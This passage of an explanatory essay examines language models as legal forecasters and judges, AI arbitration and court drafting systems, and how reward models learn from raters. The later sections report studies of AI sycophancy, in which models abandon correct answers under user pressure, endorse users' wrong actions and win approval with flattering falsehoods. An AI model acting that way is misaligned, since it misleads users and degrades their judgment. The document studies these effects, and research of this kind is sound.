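A modern language model can write out a legal analysis before it gives a forecast, but that analysis may not show whether the model is applying the law. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model received the facts and national law as stated in the judgment, and a list of the precedents the court had cited. It worked under three sets of instructions, one of which spelled out the court's four-step test for such cases.

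The researchers collected 30 cases, and three senior law students rated the model's analyses of 22 of them. The model forecast 17 or 18 of the 22 rulings correctly, depending on its instructions, while always answering "violation" would have been correct for 17.

The students scored how fully each analysis carried out the four steps by comparing it with the court's own reasoning. Analyses that led to correct forecasts averaged 4.27 out of 5, and those that led to wrong ones 4.20. Across 60 rated analyses, the ratings had almost no correlation (0.08) with whether the forecast was correct. Spelling out the four steps raised the average rating from 3.95 to 4.45 without improving the forecasts.

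In one case, a Turkish prison had withheld printouts sent to a prisoner. The model wrote that the restriction was probably unlawful, which would have been enough for a violation, but then moved on to the next step without drawing that conclusion. The court had accepted the restriction as lawful because neither side disputed it, but the model's input left out that fact. The model also missed that staff can't easily check large numbers of loose printouts for hidden messages.

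The sample is too small to show that reasoning and forecasting are unrelated in general. Even if the 60 analyses were independent, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.18 to 0.33, and they aren't independent because they concern only 22 cases. Most ratings were also near the top of the scale, which makes any correlation harder to detect. About half of the full set of 30 cases might have been in the model's training data. The result does show that a model can match a court in most cases by favouring the usual outcome, so its success rate is weak evidence that its legal analysis is sound.

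### What a forecast is good for

None of this matters much to a litigant who only wants to know the odds. Suppose a claim is worth €50,000 and costs €10,000 to pursue, win or lose. With a 60% chance of winning, the claimant would gain €20,000 on average, and with a 15% chance she would lose €2,500. The calculation is the same whether or not the court would be right to rule for her.

But she does need a reliable probability for her own kind of claim, not just the program's overall success rate, and she needs it early enough to act on. Medvedeva and McBride note that the European court's early summaries could help applicants decide whether to settle, but only after the court has taken up the complaint. In 2015 the court delivered 891 judgments on the merits and rejected or struck out about 83,700 applications, so most applicants would first want to know whether they would get a judgment at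 all.

Forecasts can also reveal inconsistency. Zambrano's method builds on work by Wang and colleagues, who trained a separate model on criminal cases from each of several Chinese regions. They gave all the models the same cases and measured how far the predicted sentences differed. Court records can't provide this comparison because real judges almost never decide the same case twice.

If two judges would rule differently in 20% of yes-or-no cases, and each case has one correct answer, then one of them is wrong whenever they differ. Their error rates add up to at least 20%, an average of at least 10%. But the models don't identify which judge is wrong, and some of the predicted disagreement may come from the models' mistakes. Both rulings may also be acceptable where the law gives judges a choice, as French custody law often does.

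### Can appeals supply the correct answer?

The bail study could compare judges' decisions with what released defendants went on to do. Most lawsuits have no such later event, so the nearest thing to an independent check is often a reversal on appeal, where a second group of judges has reviewed the ruling and given reasons for rejecting it.

However, appeal courts see an unusual selection of cases. Suppose a trial court decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. The losing parties appeal 60 of the wrong rulings and 40 of the right ones. The appeal court reverses 50 of the 60 and, by mistake, 5 of the 40. It has reversed 55% of the rulings it heard, although the trial court erred in only 10% of its cases. Half of the trial court's mistakes still stand. The US Supreme Court's 63% reversal rate is similarly misleading, because the court chooses which cases to hear and tends to choose rulings it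 might overturn.

An appeal ruling is another verdict that can be wrong. Appeal judges may share the trial judges' misreading of a statute, and the highest court's ruling is final whether or not it is right. Training a program to forecast appeals therefore only changes which evaluator it imitates. Forecasting appeals is also hard. Medvedeva and McBride cite two attempts to forecast a higher court's ruling from the lower court's decision. One had an F1 of 57%, and in the other the correlation between forecasts and results was 0.37.

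Appeals would be a more informative test of a program trained only on trial rulings. Researchers could check whether higher courts reversed appealed rulings more often when the program had predicted a different outcome. If so, the program would be identifying some rulings that more senior judges consider mistakes. The test would still miss errors that both courts make and errors that nobody appeals.

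### Forecasts that make themselves come true

All of these tests use rulings that courts made without seeing the forecasts. Pasquale and Cashwell warn that forecasts in regular use could become "an engine of influence" on the courts. Suppose a program gives a certain type of claim a 30% chance of winning, lawyers stop taking such claims, and claimants without lawyers win only 20% of the time. The next version of the program trains on those rulings, forecasts 20% and looks accurate, although the claims are as strong as before.

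Courts could produce a similar effect. Aletras and colleagues suggested that the European court might use forecasts to deal first with cases where a violation seems likely. Applicants with low forecasts would then wait longer, and some might give up. Bex and Prakken noted that if judges followed the forecasts in their rulings, the program's success rate would rise too. Medvedeva and McBride warn that the law might then stagnate.

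Forecasts can also make themselves less accurate. If people with weak claims drop them after seeing a forecast, the claims that reach court will be stronger than those in the training data, and claimants will win more often than the program predicts. Which effect is larger probably depends on who sees the forecast and what they can do about it.

Pasquale and Cashwell, like Medvedeva and McBride, argue that these dangers are real but don't measure them. In 2023, Medvedeva and McBride noted that such programs were not yet widely used, which left little to measure. A court that adopted one could test whether its forecasts influence judges by showing them the forecast in a random half of cases. If rulings matched the forecast more often in that half, the forecasts had changed some of them. Telling whether those changes were improvements would require knowing the correct rulings.

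## How does a language model rule when it is asked to decide?

Researchers built the programs described so far to forecast what a court will do. We can also give a language model the law and both sides' arguments and ask it to decide who should win. If human judges decide the same cases, we can measure how often the model's decisions match theirs. But where they differ, we still need a way to tell which decision was right.

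### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Kloehn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal adapted from a real case at an international tribunal. The invented briefs concerned one simple point of law. The files varied in whether the lower court's decision fitted an earlier precedent. They also varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically, which was legally irrelevant. Each judge saw one of the four resulting versions.

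The defendant's character mattered more than the precedent, although law professors had predicted the opposite. *Can law students replace judges in experiments of judicial decision making* (2024) compares 31 of these judges with 91 students from elite US law schools. The judges' decisions depended strongly on sympathy for the defendant and not on precedent. Of these two factors, only precedent affected the students' decisions.

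Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave the case to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Like the students, it followed precedent and ignored sympathy. They tried several ways of instructing it to act more like the human judges, but none worked. Tech.co's *Study*, a news article, says that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of its decisions and the students in 85% of theirs. It also says that sympathy swayed the judges 65% of the time, but nobody could have observed that directly, because no judge decided both a sympathetic and an unsympathetic version.

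The experiment had only about eight judges per version, so it can't measure the effect of sympathy precisely. Running GPT-4o many times doesn't make that measurement more precise, and it samples one decision-maker rather than a range of them.

### A car accident and two states' laws

In a second experiment, on a more technical question, Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case in which either Kansas or Nebraska law could apply. The answer depended partly on whether the judge was supposed to be sitting in Wyoming or South Dakota. One of those two states had a fixed rule, to apply the law of the place where the accident happened, and the other had a looser standard, to apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Which side was more sympathetic also varied between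 the files.

This time sympathy had no detectable effect, and the evidence that the law had an effect was weak at best. Spamann and Klerman (2023) found that judges who were supposed to use the looser standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead. In their 2021 draft, Klerman and Spamann also report that many judges awarded full compensation where the law seemed to require a cap.

In *Silicon Formalism* (2026), Posner and Saran gave the case to newer models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reached the legally correct result every time, under both the rule and the standard.

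A result counts as "correct" here if it matches the law as the experimenters read it. Under the fixed rule, that reading is close to ground truth because the place of the accident determines the answer. Under the looser standard, two competent judges may weigh the same connections differently, and Posner and Saran accept that a judge who departs from the expected result may be using discretion that the standard allows. A perfect score under that standard therefore partly reflects agreement with the researchers, who are themselves evaluators.

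The result also covers only one legal question with clear facts. The judges' experiment was published before OpenAI released GPT-5, so the model's training data may have included a discussion of the case. The result is still strong evidence that current models can apply a stated choice-of-law test more reliably than many judges do in 50 minutes.

### Asking for a decision and asking for a prediction

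A model that rules differently from judges may still be able to predict their rulings. Researchers can test this by asking it both how it would decide a case and how judges would. Katz and Zamir (2026) did this in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, as part of six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash short invented cases in which a legal rule conflicted with a fair result. Laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, also decided the cases.

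People balanced the rule against fairness, but models told to follow the law largely ignored justice in both their decisions and their reasoning, and models told to decide by justice disregarded the rules. Having to give reasons or seeing precedents changed people's answers but had little effect on the models'.

Asking the models to predict what judges would decide made them "somewhat" less formalist, meaning less likely to apply a rule regardless of the circumstances, but they remained far more formalist than the humans. Asking them to consider sympathy for the parties had a similarly limited effect.

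Suppose a tenant misses a legal deadline by one day because she is in hospital, and 60 out of 100 judges would excuse her. A model might reasonably rule against her because the deadline is clear. But if it is asked what a judge would do, and it can predict judges accurately, it should answer that she will probably be excused. Katz and Zamir's models moved towards the human answers when the question changed in this way, but stayed well short of them. So in cases like these, a model's own ruling is a poor forecast of a judge's, and asking the model to predict the judge only partly corrects the error.

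At least two explanations are possible. The models may not know how often judges bend rules, or they may know but answer as if they had been asked to decide. Asking for a percentage ("How many judges out of 100 would excuse her?") would help tell these apart, since it leaves less room to confuse predicting with deciding.

Katz and Zamir also found that the models' answers varied much less than people's. They consider consistency generally a virtue but discuss its drawbacks. One is that when a model errs systematically, its rulings show no disagreement that might prompt a second look.

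Low variation can also be mistaken for accuracy. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' criminal sentences with the average sentence from a group of judges. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were, and the researchers suggest that well-instructed models can therefore sentence more accurately. But suppose five judges give sentences of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 years, and a model gives 4.5. The model is half a year from the average of 4, while the judges are 1.2 years from it on average. If judges are generally too harsh and the right sentence is 3 years, the model is wrong by 1.5 years and the judges by 1.4 on average.

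### Were the judges wrong?

Posner and Saran ask whether GPT-4o was a better or worse judge for following the law more closely than the human judges did. One reading is that the human judges erred. If two defendants have the same legal case and the more likeable one wins, the court has treated like cases differently for a reason that the law excludes and that a judge could hardly give in a written opinion.

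On the other reading, the judges used judgment that students and models lack. Rules produce harsh results that their makers didn't foresee, and an experienced judge may see when to soften them. Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* He asked the audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" Students apply the law rigidly, as the models do.

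This argument is weaker than it sounds. There are many reasons not to appoint students as judges, such as their inexperience with witnesses and evidence, but they could still be right about this appeal. To show that the judges' departures were wise, we would need to know that they led to better results.

The two experiments also point in different directions. Spamann and Kloehn deliberately used a weak precedent, so a judge could depart from it without clearly breaking the law. That supports the second reading, but it doesn't explain why sympathy should decide the case instead. In the accident case, sympathy had no detectable effect, so mercy towards a likeable party can't explain the judges' departures. Judges who apply an older rule instead of the one they were given look mistaken rather than wise. Awarding full compensation despite a cap is more ambiguous, because a judge might think the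 cap unjust.

### Published reasons and actual causes

Posner attributes the models' formalism to their learning the "official story" of law. Judges' opinions present a ruling as the result of rules and precedents. They seldom mention sympathy, political pressure or relations with other courts, even when these influenced the result. A model trained on opinions may therefore learn how judges justify rulings without learning what causes them.

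This makes a language model different from the bail study's "predicted judge". A program trained on files and rulings can learn judges' unstated habit of favouring sympathetic defendants, while a model trained mainly on opinions will learn the rule the judges cite.

Katz and Zamir's prediction result fits this account but doesn't prove it. Language models' training data also includes newspapers, memoirs and research on how judges behave. Developers then train the models to follow instructions, which alone could make a model apply a rule strictly.

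If Posner is right, the consequences depend on what we want the model for. Holmes's "bad man" needs to know what the court will do, so a model that predicts rulings from the official reasons will mislead him. But if those reasons state what the law requires, a model that learns them could be more accurate than the judges while agreeing with them less. Some published reasons are bad law, though, and the model would learn those too.

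Posner also doubts that a model's own stated reasons explain its decisions. People who want to know whether sympathy, or something else the law excludes, affected a ruling therefore can't rely on the model's explanation alone. They need to change the inputs and see whether the ruling changes, as in these experiments.

### How much does the advocate matter?

In court, a judge also hears arguments from opposing lawyers. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far an advocate's skill sways an AI judge. They took 15 appeals on which the real judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four language models of varying ability wrote arguments for each side, 1,200 in all. Across 24,000 trials, twenty AI judges (some were the same model with different settings) read the facts, the legal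 question and one argument for each side, then named a winner.

Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random. A judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would therefore side with each advocate about half the time. If two advocates meet in *n* trials and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of them, the judge's persuadability is

*p* = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

This is 0 if the advocates win equally often and 0.5 if one always wins. The stronger advocate's win rate is 0.5 + *p*.

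Every AI judge was persuadable. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In the most uneven pairing, the stronger advocate won 63% to just over 90% of the time.

These win rates understate how often the advocate decides the case. If the two advocates argued every case twice, swapping sides the second time, the stronger one would win exactly once in any case decided on the merits alone. A win rate of 70% therefore requires the stronger advocate to win from both sides in at least 40% of cases, and a win rate of 90% requires this in at least 80%.

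A low score is not always good, because a judge that can't tell strong arguments from weak ones will also seem hard to persuade. Suttle and Lillis ran two further tests that help to separate these two cases. In one, they reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, they first asked each model to decide without any arguments, then showed it a single argument for the opposite result.

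| AI judge | Stronger advocate's win rate in the most uneven pairing | Rulings that changed when the order was reversed | Rulings that changed after a one-sided argument | The same, when the model also saw its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 Pro in the last three columns) | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
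| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

Changing the order reversed 58% of GPT-5-nano's rulings, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The model also accepted most one-sided arguments, even though it looks the least persuadable in the first column. Gemini had a fairly low win rate and stable answers, which suggests that it relied more on its own assessment of the case.

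Some of the changes in the order test would happen anyway, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Without arguments, Gemini gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two identical runs could differ in up to about 15% of cases. Its 11% may therefore have nothing to do with order. Claude Sonnet gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so identical runs could differ in at most 6% of cases, and this variation is less likely to explain its 18%.

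Claude Sonnet changed its ruling after 11% of one-sided arguments, but after 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. They think having two opposing parties largely removes the problem, because there is no single user to agree with.

Persuasion would be welcome if the stronger advocates were pointing out legal arguments that the judge had missed. To test this, the researchers had two of the advocate models each argue against a copy of itself and gave one side a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed side won more often with all four judges tested, but usually by a small margin. Better legal content seems to help, but it explains only part of the stronger advocates' success.

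Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100, a kappa of 0.12. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it the worst. The AI judges may be responding to features that lawyers don't value, but the graduates are a weak standard because they disagreed so often.

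The real judges had split on these cases, so there is no ground truth to show whether persuasion improved the rulings. There is also no comparison with human judges. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, acknowledges that human judges might be just as easy to persuade, and that finding out would require experimenting on them. If AI judges are easier to persuade, a party who can afford a better advocate would have a larger advantage than it does now.

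### An AI arbitrator in construction disputes

Some institutions already use language models to help decide real disputes. The American Arbitration Association, a large US provider of private dispute resolution, launched its "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that are decided on documents alone. Both parties must agree to use it. The association trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) quotes a speaker as saying that the system is "designed to replicate a human judgment".

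The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a system that summarises the parties' claims and evidence and lets the parties correct any mistakes in the summary. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final award. The parties never see the system's analysis or draft award, so only the human arbitrator can catch a flaw in its reasoning.

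The association says in its launch statement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), that starting with a narrow type of case allowed it to test the system's accuracy. Its page on the system reports that cases finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, but gives no accuracy figure. If the association tested the system by comparing its drafts with past awards, it measured only how well the drafts agreed with those awards.

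The association says that the human arbitrator always decides the case and is responsible for correcting the system's errors. But Suttle quotes its chief technology officer as saying that the idea is to "let the AI lead", with the human reviewing and validating its output. How much the human decides depends on how often arbitrators reject or substantially change a draft. An arbitrator who signs nearly every draft may agree with good work or may have stopped checking it. Having a second arbitrator decide a sample of cases without seeing the draft would be more informative than the approval rate.

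The association also uses the system in its "Resolution Simulator", which shows lawyers how an arbitrator might analyse their case before they file it. If the parties then choose AI-led arbitration, the same technology drafts the award, which is partly why the forecast may well match it.

### Drafting reasons in Shenzhen

Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, describe a different division of work in the courts of Shenzhen, in southern China. The judge reaches an initial decision, the model drafts reasons for it, and the judge revises the draft into the final judgment.

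The courts launched the system in June 2024 and have used it in more than 600,000 cases, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026). Developers further trained a leading Chinese language model on statutes, official interpretations, published judgments and legal scholarship. Eleven judges worked on the project full time to make sure it met their colleagues' needs. The system also summarises the facts, identifies the disputed issues and suggests questions for the hearing.

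The system looks up statutes in an official database while it drafts, to reduce invented law. Liu told Yicai that the remaining risk of factual errors is very low and that many judges who had used the system reported the same. User feedback is useful, but it misses mistakes that users don't notice. The Supreme People's Court is building the system's functions into its national platform, with trials in 23 courts before a wider launch.

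The judge signs the judgment and bears sole responsibility for it. China's top judge, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" (Caixin Global, 2026). Shenzhen's judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before (Zheng, 2026). If their working hours stayed the same, their time per case fell by about a third.

Since the judge decides first, the model has less opportunity to steer the result than in the American system, though its summary of the facts may already have influenced the judge. The greater risk, which Liu calls an "echo of bias", is that the model strengthens a decision that was wrong from the start. A judge who has to write out the reasons may discover that they don't support the ruling, but a model asked to justify the ruling will produce a well-organised argument for it anyway. Liu stresses that there isn't yet enough evidence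 for this concern. The courts could test it by having the model draft reasons for both outcomes in a random sample of cases and checking whether judges then change their initial decisions more often.

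## What do reward models learn from raters?

The AI arbitrator learned from awards by professionals who had studied both sides of a dispute. Developers train chatbots on a much quicker verdict, a rater's choice between two answers. Manning's textbook chapter *Preference Data* explains that they rely on these choices because nobody can write down a precise formula for a good answer.

### From choices to scores

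Building a reward model takes three steps:

1. A language model writes two or more answers to each of many prompts.
2. A rater compares a pair of answers and chooses one.
3. The developer fits a model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score, so that the differences between scores predict the raters' choices.

The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

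probability that a rater prefers A = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

This is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities.

The developer fits the scores by minimising a penalty. For each comparison, the penalty is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice.

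Suppose someone asks, "Can astronauts see the Great Wall of China from the Moon? I've always believed they can." Answer A warmly agrees, and answer B correctly says they can't. Out of 100 raters, 70 choose A.

| Lead of the false answer A over B | Predicted share choosing A | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| −0.85 | 30% | 0.95 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73 |

The best fit scores the false answer higher than the true one by 0.85, which is ln(70/30). Scoring the true answer higher by the same amount produces the largest penalty in the table. The calculation uses only the raters' choices, so the truth affects the scores only if it affects those choices.

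If 70 of the 100 raters had chosen B instead, B would get the higher score. So the same calculation can also remove a minority's mistakes, as in the denoising described earlier.

Developers rarely have 100 verdicts on the same pair of answers, so a reward model has to learn from raters' choices across many questions. It learns which features are more common in chosen answers than in rejected ones. Some of these features, such as length and tone, are much easier to detect than truth.

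### Confidence, layout and length

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested how tone affects raters. The researchers told language models to sound authoritative or hesitant, or gave them no instruction about tone. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample. The table leaves out answers that refused the request.

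| Tone | Answers with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative answers, while the crowdworkers found the fewest in them. The crowdworkers had been asked to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, so many of them probably missed errors because they didn't make the effort to check, not because they had no way to. Other crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and these ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers sounded. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because good answers may also sound more assured.

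Hosking and colleagues also measured how well crowdworkers agreed with one another, using a statistic that, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement was 0.94 on whether an answer refused the request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error. Both figures count as good agreement. Crowdworkers can agree with one another and still differ from the researchers as much as the table shows, because they can overlook the same errors.

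Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched seven sets of preference data without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a program to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length. They left out questions with objectively correct answers.

On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two AI models, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's win rate by 19 percentage points, while refusing a request lowered it by 31. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of crowdworkers' choices from the AI company Anthropic, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered the win rate by 14 points. In Community Alignment, which collected choices from people in five countries, being optimistic and leaving out criticism raised it by 12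 points.

The datasets also conflict on refusals. Crowdworkers in HH-RLHF favoured answers that turned down violent or illegal requests, whereas LMArena's voters disliked refusals. A reward model trained on HH-RLHF can therefore score refusals of such requests higher than one trained on LMArena votes.

Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined data used to train four reward models. When only one of two answers used list formatting, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers to strengthen one feature at a time, and the models they tested favoured the more structured version in 89.5% of cases. A model can turn a moderate tendency among raters into nearly a rule because it gives the higher score each time to the kind of answer raters usually chose. Across five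 features, the models' choices conflicted with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases. The conflict was greatest for vague answers and jargon, so most raters did not share some of the models' biases.

Correcting for a known bias can create another. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking. Developers had trained several of the newer ones not to favour long answers, and these sometimes scored a short wrong answer to a maths problem above a long correct one. The models' accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length is likely to affect how much a model rewards flattery and expressed confidence, because all these features carry some information about quality.

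### How researchers measure sycophancy

A common test for sycophancy keeps the question the same and changes what the user says about it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots this way. The chatbots praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it. They also abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure, and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of questions. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

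To test whether raters' choices could explain this, the researchers had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, although no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also helped an answer win, but the two preferences conflict when the user is wrong.

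The researchers then examined such conflicts directly, using 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the flattering answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering answer higher 45% of the time. These figures overstate how often it would score ordinary flattery higher, because the researchers had used a reward model to choose each flattering answer from 4,096 attempts.

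Agreeing with the user isn't always sycophantic, since the user may be right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge both whether the user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which raters chose the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

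| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena (now LMArena) | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the claim that raters generally like flattery, because much of the preference for agreement appears where agreeing is right. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly on invalid moral claims.

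Even raters who never make a mistake can teach a reward model to favour agreement with the user. Suppose raters compare two answers to each of 100 questions, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees, and always choose the true one. If users are right on 80 of the questions, the agreeing answer wins 80 times. A reward model that can't distinguish true answers from false ones will fit these choices best by scoring the agreeing answer ln(80/20), or about 1.39, higher. It will then favour the wrong answer on all 20 questions where the user is mistaken.

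A reward model that can identify the correct answer may still give too much weight to agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a reward model ranked the correct answer first when the user offered no opinion. When the user then suggested a wrong answer, the five models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases. The top-ranked model did so in 31%. The researchers also tried to remove the models' internal signal for agreement, but this made the models worse at agreeing with users who were right. We would expect this if agreement had been a useful clue to correctness in the training data.

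### Three ways flattery wins approval

Some raters can't tell that the flattering answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues showed crowdworkers, who had no internet access, a flattering answer and a correction with an explanation. The crowdworkers usually chose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They weren't the people being flattered, so their errors probably didn't come from a wish to be agreed with. More time, better tools or more expert raters should reduce this kind of error.

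Other raters could spot the error but prefer the agreeing answer, perhaps because it seems kinder. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest that raters may also favour answers that match their own beliefs. They therefore conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment doesn't support this conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, but Movva and colleagues report that Community Alignment's annotators also started their own conversations. The difference must have some other cause, such as the instructions or the kinds of answers on offer. To test the conjecture, researchers could give the same pairs of answers to the people who wrote the prompts and to strangers. Fact-checking tools would be of little help to raters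 who already know that the answer is wrong.

In the third case, the developer uses ordinary users' approval as the training signal, for example by counting thumbs-up clicks. The person being flattered is then also the evaluator, and there is no independent rater who might catch a flattering falsehood. OpenAI partly blamed such a signal for an unusually flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025.

### When does a preference for agreement reach the score?

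Shapira and colleagues worked out when raters' choices lead a reward model to favour agreement with a false belief. The result depends only on pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. The log-odds for each pair are ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula and the data are unlimited, the reward model gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones exactly when the average of these log-odds is positive.

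The kind of answer that wins more often can have the lower average score. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a flattering answer to each of nine clumsy corrections, but only 2% prefer it to a tenth, very clear correction. Flattery wins nine of the ten match-ups and 54% of all votes. Its log-odds of being preferred are +0.41 in nine match-ups and −3.89 in the other, so their average is slightly negative, and the corrections have a slightly higher average score.

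To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed a right one. For each, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

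These reward models preferred answers that corrected the user on most of the prompts. Sharma and colleagues found that using Claude 2's reward model to choose among answers reduced some forms of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. A modified reward model, which was given an explicit request for truthful answers before scoring, reduced sycophancy further, so the original still scored sycophantic answers too highly.

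### How people respond to flattering chatbots

Users tend to approve of flattering chatbots even when the flattery affects their judgment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with people giving advice and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On Reddit posts where the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

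The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those who got the endorsing chatbot felt 25% more in the right, were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and were 13% more inclined to use the chatbot again. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality. In a separate experiment with invented conflicts, telling people that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but didn't reduce its effect on their judgment.

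None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking disapproval rather than enjoying flattery.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared a default chatbot, given no special instructions, with three versions of the same model: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly flattering and one told to be strongly flattering. On a benchmark in which a simulated user repeatedly disputed the model's answers, the accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly flattering version 8.7%.

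The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions and another 198 use one for feedback on emails. Participants rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated the flattering versions no higher than the default. In these tasks, users' ratings would discourage a developer from making the default less flattering but give no reason to make it more flattering.

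The participants may have disliked the accuracy-first version's manner. They never saw the benchmark questions, so they weren't choosing a wrong answer over a right one. Naveed and Fain also found no significant difference in how often people changed their opinions or in the quality of their final emails. The harm Cheng and colleagues found may depend on the subject, since people have more at stake in a quarrel with a friend than in a discussion of plastic bags.

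People can recognise flattery when asked about it. In a test of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), a questionnaire covering uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement, participants scored highly sycophantic chatbots more than two standard deviations higher than less sycophantic ones. Yet participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described flattering chatbots as "objective" or "fair".

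Recognising flattery may not put people off. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that most people given a choice picked a sycophantic AI over more balanced ones. They chose it because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because the advice was better. Asking users about the quality of the advice might therefore give developers a better signal than counting return visits, but it wouldn't solve the problem, because Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated flattering replies as higher in quality.

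### Causes other than human raters

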